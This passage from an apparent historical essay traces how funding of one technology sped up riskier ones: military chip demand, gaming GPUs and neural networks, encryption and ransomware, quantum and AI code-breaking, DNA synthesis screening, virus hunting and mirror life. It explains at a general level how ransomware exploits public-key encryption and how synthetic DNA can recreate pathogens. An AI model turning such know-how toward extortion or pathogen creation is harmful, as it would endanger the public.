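In this case, the more dangerous technology came first, which is unusual: a missile programme helped to bring cheap electronics to civilians. But orders from Apollo, a peaceful programme, must also have given the Minuteman II some help, since both programmes bought from the same young industry. The yearly figures do not show how much, because they combine NASA's purchases with those of the armed forces.

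People in the industry predicted that chips would spread to civilian products, but they underestimated how quickly the share of production going to military and space users would fall. In 1964 Noyce thought these users might still take as much as 55 per cent in 1970, but their share was already down to 37 per cent in 1968. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported a projection of $400 million in sales by 1968, which was about a quarter too high. These market forecasts were written for people who hoped to sell more chips, and they gave a funder little reason to think about what enemies, criminals or AI researchers might do with cheap computing power.

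### How much military demand mattered

Historians agree that military demand sped up computing, but disagree about how much. MacKenzie thinks some kind of supercomputer would have existed without the weapons laboratories, though engineers would have had a less definite idea of what made one fast. Ruttan reports two stronger views. Kenneth Flamm thought companies would probably have developed the modern computer anyway, but far more slowly. Paul Edwards thought American computers would have arrived a decade or more later without the money and urgency of the war. Ruttan thinks both understate the delay.

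Ruttan also wrote an alternative timetable for a world in which military spending had no effect on computing. In it, the first commercial computer arrives in 1960 rather than the early 1950s, and the mass-producible version of the integrated circuit arrives in 1968, about nine years late. Small business computers appear in 1980, about fifteen years after the first successful ones in reality. Personal computers follow in 1983, about eight years late, but don't spread rapidly until 2004. Ruttan admits that the dates are subjective, and the length of the delay varies for no obvious reason. The timetable is more useful as an illustration of his argument than as an estimate.

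The historian Matthew Hersch makes the strongest claim, telling Haddad (2026), in *Funding the future*, that without support from the American government "the digital electronic computer would not exist". He argues that universities would have run out of money for the work and no other country could have taken over, since bombing had destroyed German experiments, Britain had broken up its wartime code-breaking machines, and the Soviet Union could not make semiconductors in bulk. This may be true of the 1940s, but it is hard to accept for all later decades. John Atanasoff had demonstrated an electronic digital computer at Iowa State University by 1940, and Ruttan includes that event in his hypothetical history without military spending. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor to improve telephone exchanges. Banks, insurers and airlines had plenty of data to process, which would have given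 manufacturers a reason to keep trying to build computers.

Japan provides some evidence that a country can build a strong computer industry with little military demand. Its government declared computers a strategic industry in 1960, and after about 25 years of civilian support, Japanese companies could compete with American ones. But the Japanese companies were trying to catch up with IBM, so they already knew that computers worked and would sell. Japan's experience is weaker evidence about whether private companies could have succeeded without government support, or how long the first computers would have taken to develop without military funding.

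The evidence for integrated circuits is a little clearer. Two companies came up with the idea within about a year of each other, which suggests that someone would have invented the chip around then anyway. But private customers spent only about $1 million on chips in 1963 and $6 million in 1964, far too little for manufacturers to have learned as fast as they did. Government orders probably brought cheap chips forward by several years, though perhaps not by the nine years in Ruttan's timetable. Econometric studies of defence research estimate average effects across many industries, so they can't replace this kind of evidence about a single product.

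### Graphics chips and neural networks

Governments also paid for the early research behind computer graphics. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) describes how Ivan Sutherland did pioneering work on virtual reality at Harvard with money from several defence agencies. General Electric and a few other companies tried to follow it up but found that products were many years away, so the work continued at universities with public money. By the late 1990s, Microsoft had a large graphics research group, mainly because of video games.

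Games also created a mass market for graphics chips. A three-dimensional game has to calculate the colour of about a million points on the screen, dozens of times a second. The calculation for one point hardly depends on the others and mostly uses the same instructions, so chip designers gave graphics processors many small processing units that worked in parallel. This design resembled Slotnick's SOLOMON, but this time millions of households were willing to pay for it. By 2010 Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, was selling a gaming card with 512 such units for about $500.

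A neural network needs similar arithmetic. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. Training involves repeatedly showing the network examples and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition that a chip can do in parallel.

At first, researchers who wanted to use a graphics chip for other calculations had to write them as instructions for drawing an image. Nvidia's CUDA, a programming system announced in 2006 and released the following year, let them write ordinary programs for the chips instead. It ran on the same cards that gamers bought, so a student could get started for a few hundred dollars. Gamers supplied most of the money, but Nvidia's shareholders bore the risk of CUDA, because the company paid for the extra circuitry and software years before it had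 many customers for them.

Neural-network researchers adopted the chips quickly once they became easier to program. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford University reported that a graphics processor could train large networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary dual-core processor. For one network with 100 million weights, this cut the training time from several weeks to about a day. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network to recognise objects in photographs, using two gaming cards for five or six days. Their entry in that year's ImageNet competition, which combined several such networks, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Most researchers in computer vision switched to neural networks over the next few years.

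A few people had described parts of this link in advance. In 2005 Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard published a paper in which they trained a small neural network on a graphics processor about three times as fast as on an ordinary processor. They argued that special hardware for machine learning usually failed because it was expensive and soon out of date, whereas graphics chips were already in every personal computer. Buck later led the development of CUDA at Nvidia, so at least one person there knew about this use before the product existed. But the paper presented the use as good news and did not mention any danger from more capable AI.

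In a 2008 essay on AI as a global risk, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that more computing power would make AI easier to build, even for people who did not understand what they were building, without making it any easier to make safe. This warning came four years before the Toronto result, but it concerned computers in general, and nobody could have used it to decide whether graphics chips in particular were a problem. The 2005 paper identified the chips but not the danger, so neither document connected the two.

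Even if someone had foreseen the full risk, there would have been no obvious person or body to warn. The Atomic Energy Commission was a single agency that knew why it was buying computers and could have stopped. Video games had many millions of buyers, who wanted better graphics and had no reason to ask what else the chips could do. Nvidia could have acted, but it was looking for new customers. A government could in principle have restricted the chips, but in 2008 it would have had to justify interfering with a popular form of entertainment because of a research field that many computer scientists considered a dead end.

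How much earlier modern AI arrived because of games depends a lot on how much faster graphics chips were than ordinary processors. The Stanford figure of 70 times was a best case against a modest processor. In 2010 engineers at Intel, which had an obvious interest in the result, tuned programs for both kinds of chip and found an average advantage of only two and a half times across 14 tasks. If ordinary processors doubled in speed for the same price every two years, an advantage of two and a half times would equal less than three years of progress, and one of 70 times about twelve.

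The true figure for neural networks is probably between these estimates, and nearer the low end for well-funded organisations. In 2012 Google researchers trained a network with a billion weights on 1,000 ordinary machines. A year later, a Stanford group trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics processors. Google could have continued without these chips for a while, but most university laboratories could not have. A reasonable guess is that gamers brought the growth of neural networks forward by about three to six years and let far more people work on them.

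Gamers remained Nvidia's most important customers until the middle of 2020, when sales to data centres, the large computing sites where companies train and run most AI systems, overtook sales for games. Some of the cards counted as sales for games were bought by people mining cryptocurrency. In November 2026 Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres supplied about 93 per cent of it, so games supplied no more than about 7 per cent.

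## Encryption, digital money and ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. In 1996, two cryptographers explained how it would work, about 17 years before criminals first made large sums from it. By contrast, hardly anyone foresaw that video games would help to build AI.

### How encryption can lock people out of their own files

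In older kinds of encryption, the same key locks and unlocks a message, so two people have to share that key before they can communicate securely. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976, uses a pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it.

RSA, the best-known public-key system, dates from 1977. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and its private key depends on the primes themselves. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but if they are large enough, no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. The two keys let a shopper's browser set up a secure connection with a shop it has never contacted before.

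The US National Science Foundation and the US Navy paid for some of the work on RSA encryption. Their funding probably did not speed up its invention by much. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the same ideas by 1974 and kept them secret until 1997.

The NSF also helped pay for research that warned of the danger. In *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung (1996) set out to find harmful uses of cryptography before criminals did. They knew of one failed attempt at extortion, the AIDS Information Trojan of 1989, which scrambled victims' files and demanded a licence fee. Its author had used a single key for locking and unlocking and left it inside the program, so experts could extract it and undo the damage. Public-key encryption removes this flaw because the malicious program needs to carry only the public key, while the attacker keeps the private key elsewhere.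 A victim can then understand the whole program and still be unable to recover the files.

Young and Yung supported this with two formal claims. If everyone had unlimited computing power, an attacker could have no advantage over a victim who held a copy of the program, because either both could undo the damage or neither could. With realistic computing power, an attacker can do damage that only the attacker can reverse, provided the encryption is strong and the victim has no backup. The attack depends on the same mathematical difficulty that protects a shopper's card number, so a government could not remove it for extortionists without also removing it for shops.

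Ransomware is a follow-on coupling, and the channel was shared tools, in this case published methods that anyone could use.

### The missing payment system

Collecting the money is usually a kidnapper's hardest problem. The attacker in the 1996 paper also demands a ransom, but the paper has little on how the attacker could receive it without the police tracing the payment. It discusses electronic money mainly as something to steal. Malicious software could find digital cash on a computer, encrypt it, and hold all of it until the owner handed over half.

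In a 2017 article, also titled *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung recall proposing that attackers could extort electronic money, and add that this now happens with bitcoin. Their recollection is a little generous, because the original passage is about taking digital cash hostage and does not clearly describe using it to pay for the return of other files.

Other researchers had already described the payment problem. In 1982 the cryptographer David Chaum, who wanted to protect shoppers from surveillance, published a way for a bank to issue digital coins that it could not later link to the customer who withdrew them. Ten years later Sebastiaan von Solms and David Naccache showed that a kidnapper could use the same property to collect an untraceable ransom. Young and Yung cite their paper. By 1996 several groups, one including Yung, had designed digital cash whose anonymity a trusted authority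 could lift after a crime. Researchers had thus described both the encryption and the payment methods that ransomware would need, and a partial remedy for the payment problem, before any of it was a practical concern.

That remedy needed an authority to run it. Chaum's company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in 1998, and the digital money that eventually succeeded had no central authority. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described Bitcoin in 2008 and launched it in January 2009. Thousands of computers keep a shared public list of payments, and no bank or court can cancel an entry. Nakamoto presented this as a benefit because it protected sellers from customers who reversed a payment after taking the goods. As far as anyone knows, Nakamoto had no grant or investors, so there was no funder to warn.

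### What Bitcoin changed

Criminals were using public-key encryption for extortion by 2006, before Bitcoin existed, with a family of malicious programs called Gpcode. They took payment through online services such as e-gold, whose owners could be prosecuted, and the sums stayed small. According to Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life*, extortionists still lacked two things after 1996: a means of communication that the police could not easily monitor, which the Tor network provided from 2004, and a way to take payment outside financial regulation.

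CryptoLocker, the first very profitable ransomware campaign, began in September 2013 and accepted bitcoin. The US Department of Justice said that it had infected more than 234,000 computers, and cited an estimate that victims paid over $27 million in the first two months. CryptoLocker also accepted prepaid vouchers, so Bitcoin may not have been essential at this stage. Bitcoin mattered more as ransoms grew, because a criminal can collect a few hundred dollars in vouchers but not $22 million, the amount that Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, paid in bitcoin in 2024.

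Estimates of total ransom payments vary widely. In 2017 Young and Yung put them at $1 billion a year, but academic and industry researchers who followed bitcoin payments in the same period could trace only about $16 million over two years. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, is the usual source for recent totals. It estimates that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. Its first estimate for 2024 was $814 million, which it raised after linking more accounts to criminals, so the 2025 figure will probably rise too. The totals leave out payments to accounts that Chainalysis has not identified, as well as the cost of disruption, which can be far larger than the ransom. Change Healthcare's parent company put the cost of the attack on Change Healthcare at about $3 billion.

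Cryptocurrency is one of several causes of ransomware's growth. Many victims had no usable backups, the main defence that Young and Yung recommended, and others had not installed updates. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries by exploiting a flaw for which a fix was already available. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, had discovered the flaw and kept it secret until someone leaked it. Safe havens also helped the attackers. Chainalysis attributed about three-quarters of ransomware income in 2021 to groups with links to Russia, which does not extradite its citizens.

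Poor backups and the safety of criminals in Russia help explain why ransomware did so much damage, but both were already present in 2005, so they do little to explain why it took off after 2013. The spread of internet connections may account for some of the timing, as may criminals learning from each other's success. Criminals can also take large sums through ordinary banks. In 2023, businesses reported to the FBI that they had lost $2.9 billion to fraudulent emails that tricked staff into sending money to the wrong account. But those victims did not know they were paying a criminal, whereas a victim of extortion does and can alert the bank at once. On balance, cryptocurrency probably brought large-scale ransomware forward by at least several years.

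Investigators can still pursue criminals who use Bitcoin, because its record of payments is public. In 2021 American investigators recovered 64 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, had paid in ransom a month earlier.

The 1996 paper easily passes the test for a dated warning and was specific enough to act on, but few people did. According to Young and Yung, some listeners insisted that the attack gained a criminal no more than deleting the files would, and others that no victim would ever pay. A specialist who reviewed their 2004 book on the subject judged it to be of little practical use. Acting on the warning would have cost little, since backups also protect against fires and broken disks. The paper may have given criminals the idea, but Gpcode came ten years later and CryptoLocker seventeen, which suggests that a lack of the idea was not holding them back.

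### The American attempt to restrict encryption

While Young and Yung were writing, the US government was trying to limit strong encryption for a different reason. It wanted to keep reading the messages of criminals and foreign governments. Export rules classed strong encryption as a weapon, so American companies generally sold foreigners software with keys only 40 bits long. In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them with a key split between two federal agencies.

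FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate in 1997 that unbreakable encryption would devastate the fight against crime and terrorism by letting drug traffickers, spies and terrorists plan in secret. This warning also has a known date and a clear mechanism, but the harm it described was secret communication, and extortion was hardly part of the public argument.

Very few people bought the Clipper chip, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits. The damage Freeh predicted did appear, but a decade or more later than he expected. The federal courts' report on wiretaps for 2000 counted 22 in which investigators met encryption, and it did not stop them from reading the messages in any of those cases. That changed in the 2010s, when phones and messaging apps began to encrypt by default. In the meantime, police forces found other sources of evidence, such as location records.

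The restrictions left foreign customers of American software with encryption that a student could break. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a person with enough computers could try them one by one. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break one using spare time on about 120 machines, and in 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley needed three and a half hours. The 128-bit keys allowed within the United States have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values. Weak export-grade encryption also stayed in web software long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using it.

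In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The estimate supported the case of software companies, which were then campaigning against the controls. As a rough comparison, Americans bought about $1.2 trillion of goods online in 2024. If weak encryption had reduced that figure by 1 per cent, the lost sales would have been $12 billion in a single year, well over ten times the known ransoms worldwide.

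The export controls would also have done little to prevent ransomware, because criminals would not have applied for licences and the experimental program that Young and Yung built contained its own encryption code. Young and Yung favoured restrictions on a smaller scale. They wanted the administrators of each computer system to control and audit which programs used its encryption tools, which would have placed very little burden on online shops.

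### Quantum computers

Shor's algorithm is probably the clearest warning in the history of technology that an invention would lead to a particular harm. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proved that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA encryption. Quantum computers store information in the states of very small physical systems. Scientists had mainly hoped to use them to simulate physics and chemistry.

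Shor turned the problem of finding prime factors into one of finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. If a starting number does not work, one tries another. For a number hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the length of the pattern, but a quantum computer could find it efficiently. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main kind of public-key system in use.

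Some funders of quantum computing welcomed its link to code-breaking, as some of Luft Hansa's funders had welcomed a similar link in aviation. The NSA was paying for academic research on quantum computing within a few years of Shor's result. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that a $79.7 million NSA research programme included work on a quantum computer for breaking codes. Chemists who hope to use these machines have therefore benefited from money meant for code-breaking.

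The same warning gave defenders decades to prepare. According to the mathematician Michele Mosca, some secrets will get out if the years they must stay secret, plus the years it takes to replace the encryption, add up to more than the years until someone builds a code-breaking machine. For medical records that must stay private for 15 years, on a system that takes 10 years to replace, work has to start 25 years before that machine exists. The danger starts early because spies can store messages now and read them later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) warns that adversaries are already doing this.

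In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers to submit replacements based on problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. It published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, 30 years after the warning but before anyone had a quantum computer that could break the old systems. The public competition also eliminated weak designs. One candidate, SIKE, had been under review for several years when researchers broke it in about an hour on a laptop.

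### Weaknesses found by AI

By 2026 AI models could find flaws in encryption without a quantum computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how the company's model Claude found a much better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum standard that had survived two years of expert review. The attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to develop. It cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, making it about 67 million times easier. Claude also sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, by 200 to 800 times. Neither result endangered any system in use.

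On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some current encryption, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Neither company named the affected systems or published its methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses from outsiders, including one cryptographer's inference that ordinary computers may be able to attack a common form of elliptic-curve encryption.

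People had forecast this link, but mostly very late. Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, surveyed the connections between cryptography and machine learning in 1991. He was interested in programs that would learn how a cipher behaves from examples, which is quite different from a general-purpose model doing original mathematics. Anthropic came much closer in a July post, where it said it expected models to find important weaknesses soon and asked how researchers should react if one affected systems in use. In September, Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI mathematics might break public-key encryption because this encryption rests on unproven assumptions.

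Both documents came before the announcement, but Pimpale's may have come after the discovery. The companies are keeping the exact dates secret, and Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Anthropic had paused such research by October. Either way, a few months' notice came much too late to affect the investment that had made the models good at mathematics.

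Defenders were better prepared than these dates suggest, because they were already replacing the vulnerable systems to guard against quantum computers. According to the joint statement, the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green had said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it also undermined the new systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

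The US government is again considering restrictions, this time on research into breaking encryption. Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI work in this area at the NSA's request. The NSA was weighing rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see important findings first. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that trying to break encryption makes it stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026).

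Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so others can probably find them too. GCHQ kept its discovery secret but was only a few years ahead of Diffie and Hellman, at a time when far fewer people worked on cryptography. Withholding the details of an attack still makes sense while organisations replace the systems it threatens, since even a six-month delay would help. A long halt to the research is harder to justify, because it would also stop American companies from checking whether the replacements are sound.

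## Pathogen research, DNA synthesis and mirror life

Cryptographers described ransomware 17 years before it became a large business, but few people acted on what they wrote. Biologists have been better at stopping risky research. In 1974 they postponed some of their own experiments, and since 2023 the US government has given up two lines of research, the search for unknown animal viruses and the creation of mirror-image organisms, because of what they might lead to. Controlling the DNA that laboratories order from companies took much longer.

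### Recombinant DNA and the Soviet weapons programme

In 1972 and 1973, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. This technique, recombinant DNA, is the basis of genetic engineering, and drug companies now use it to make insulin and vaccines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid for much of the California research.

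The biologists themselves warned of the hazards. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. As far as anyone knows, every scientist complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the NIH turned their recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded.

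The participants mainly considered accidents, such as the escape of a modified bacterium that caused disease. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. One working group still called military use perhaps the greatest danger and urged a treaty against it, but the conference's closing statement did not take this up. Governments had already negotiated a ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the meeting.

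The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had given the missing warning five years earlier, in August 1970, when he told diplomats at the Geneva disarmament talks that molecular biology could lead to far worse biological weapons than the existing ones. It was too early for him to name the technique.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention after signing it. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade Soviet leaders that molecular biology had military uses and that their country was falling behind. They approved a secret programme in 1973 and set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, the following year. Soviet biological weapons work eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments began to grasp the scale of this work only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

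Western research helped the Soviet programme mainly through published methods, which Soviet scientists could use. NIH money therefore probably brought this part of the programme forward by some years. It seems to have made less difference to the weapons that were ready for use, which came mostly from older methods. Ovchinnikov also wanted a military programme to pay for Soviet genetics, which was still recovering from decades of political persecution, so some of the weapons money supported ordinary biology.

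A debate about weapons at Asilomar would have come too late to change the Soviet decision, but it might have drawn attention to the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which is that nobody enforces it. Sandberg contrasts the convention with the ban on chemical weapons, which has a fairly effective enforcement body.

### DNA made to order

No single funder paid for cheap DNA synthesis. Companies make DNA to order, and most of their customers are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories, as Mehta and Hopkins report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026). The products include influenza vaccines and diagnostic tests, according to *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017). The price of making a gene fell more than tenfold in under two decades.

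The danger became public in 2002, when Eckard Wimmer and two colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for the work. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, point out that the result was not very surprising, because two other scientists had produced poliovirus from a DNA copy in 1981. But Wimmer's group needed only the virus's published sequence, while the earlier work had started from the virus itself. Wimmer told the *New York Times* that he meant the study as a warning about terrorists.

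In 2005 American government scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people and no longer existed in nature. Demonstrations like this draw attention to a danger, but they also help anyone who wants to repeat them.

In June 2004 George Church, a biologist at Harvard, proposed that companies selling synthetic DNA check every order against a list of dangerous pathogens. He also wanted licences for DNA synthesis machines and a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at different companies. A few companies already screened orders with software that compared each one with a database of pathogens. If the software found a match, an employee looked into the customer.

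Congress's first attempt at a law, in December 2004, made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, but it defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in smallpox vaccine. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA, which the supplier delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped design the order to minimise the hazard. In December 2006 a US federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and proposed that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that met them.

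The government took almost 20 years to turn that last idea into lasting policy. It issued voluntary guidance in 2010, after industry groups had written their own codes. The cost of screening was a constant problem, because the price of DNA kept falling while the employees who checked suspicious orders cost as much as ever. Epstein and colleagues report that two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper check without human review in 2009, then withdrew it within months after critics called it less effective.

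The Biden administration tied research grants to the screening of DNA orders in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a government agency has tested, and report orders that raise concern. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

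Private laboratories are exempt, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes experts on other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules cover only new machines, so the many already in laboratories could still be misused. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary checks to verified ones but doubted that the agency in charge would get enough money.

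The industry wants a law that covers everyone, since careful companies now compete with others that skip the checks. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which manufacturers of synthetic DNA and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress for such a law. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

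There is no public record of an attack with a pathogen made from ordered DNA. Screening may have deterred someone, but buying DNA is only the first step in a difficult process, and there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. The lack of attacks is therefore only weak evidence that screening works or that the warnings were exaggerated.

### The search for unknown viruses

From 2009 to 2019 the American foreign aid agency, USAID, ran PREDICT, a $208 million programme that looked for unknown viruses in animals that might infect people. Makowski's *Zoonotic Disease Research Program Shut Down* traces the programme to an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu. In May 2021 USAID's *Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens* invited applications to run a successor, DEEP VZN. It was to cost $125 million over five years and train staff in 12 countries to collect and analyse viruses safely. It was to target three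 virus families, which include the viruses that cause Covid-19, Ebola and Nipah disease.

USAID argued that many of the worst new diseases come from animals, and that if health officials knew which viruses were circulating nearby, they could watch for the first human infections and start earlier on tests and vaccines. Some virologists doubted this even before Covid-19. Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* in 2018 that there were far too many animal viruses for anyone to predict which would cause a pandemic, and that health agencies would do more good by spending the money on monitoring people.

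Other critics feared an accident during collection or in a laboratory. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, raised a different objection to a Senate subcommittee in August 2022. He argued that identifying viruses that could cause a pandemic and publishing their genomes would give the world a list of weapons, because people with the right training could make a virus from its sequence. This is a follow-on coupling that depends on a third technology, DNA synthesis. Before synthesis became cheap, a list of dangerous viruses would have been of little use to someone without samples.

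James Risch, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, questioned USAID about the programme for more than two years. In a May 2023 letter (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2023), he welcomed new safeguards but recalled "serious lapses" in the management of PREDICT and doubted that USAID could control its contractors. In July, USAID began winding down the programme with Washington State University, which led it (Donovan Smith, *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns*, 2023). The programme had received about 10 per cent of its money and had not begun field work, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*.

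DEEP VZN discovered no viruses, so nobody can say whether it would have prevented a pandemic, caused one or done neither. The closest evidence comes from PREDICT, which ran for ten years. Investigators have not traced an outbreak to it, although some people suspect that Covid-19 began with an accident in Wuhan, where PREDICT had a partner laboratory. But a funder could learn very little even from ten years known to be free of accidents. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 26 per cent, a programme would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. A funder would worry about far smaller risks. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, so a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of something similar would mean 15,000 expected deaths a year.

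The cancellation shows that critics can stop a programme when a single agency pays for it and has spent little, though it is weaker evidence about the viruses themselves. It's less clear which argument worked. Risch says he held up all the money because virus hunting was outside USAID's remit and the agency lacked the controls to prevent an outbreak (Vote Smart carries his statement). USAID said only that such work was not a priority. Esvelt's warning about a list identified the link to weapons most precisely, but it may have had little to do with the decision.

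### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Chemists can make some of the mirror-image forms. Mirror-image proteins might become useful drugs because they seem to last longer in the body and provoke less of an immune response, according to BBC Science Focus. A bacterium built entirely of mirror-image molecules could produce such drugs in bulk. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million towards designing and building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

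In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Several of them had once hoped to create such bacteria. The group feared that the property that makes mirror drugs last would also protect a mirror bacterium. Immune systems might fail to detect it, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to digest it. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and it might be impossible to remove from the environment.

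"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless strong new evidence showed that the danger was small. It asked funders to declare that they would not pay for research with that goal. Its recommendations would leave scientists free to make mirror-image molecules for drugs and to build ordinary cells from scratch. It also said governments should consider controls on a few enabling technologies that would bring a mirror cell much closer.

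The link between safer and riskier research is hardest to manage in that middle ground. Mirror chemistry and the construction of ordinary cells are useful and fairly safe, but making a mirror organism would require both. A funder who looks at only one of these fields may see no reason to stop funding it.

Some researchers thought the call came too early. Mirror life is more than ten years away by some estimates, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports doubts about imposing a moratorium before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that restraint has to come early because containment could become impossible as soon as someone succeeds. This seems right if the danger is as great as the scientists who issued the warning believe, but nobody can test that directly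 without making the organism.

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has objected that fear of mirror life could halt useful work on mirror-image molecules. The December warning was meant to avoid this, but a cautious funder might still reject any proposal with "mirror" in its title.

Supporters of the warning set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the risks, benefits and possible rules for each technical milestone. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisers warned that researchers were getting closer to being able to make a mirror organism and had already built some of the basic parts, including enzymes, according to BBC Science Focus.

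The first firm decision by a large funder came on 20 July 2026, in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy ends federal funding for several kinds of research that make pathogens more dangerous, and a footnote adds that this "includes creation of mirror organisms". The policy doesn't define a mirror organism or list the preliminary work that researchers may still do. It also bars funding for recreating extinct pathogens, as government scientists did with the 1918 virus. As of September, no government had passed a law against mirror life, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

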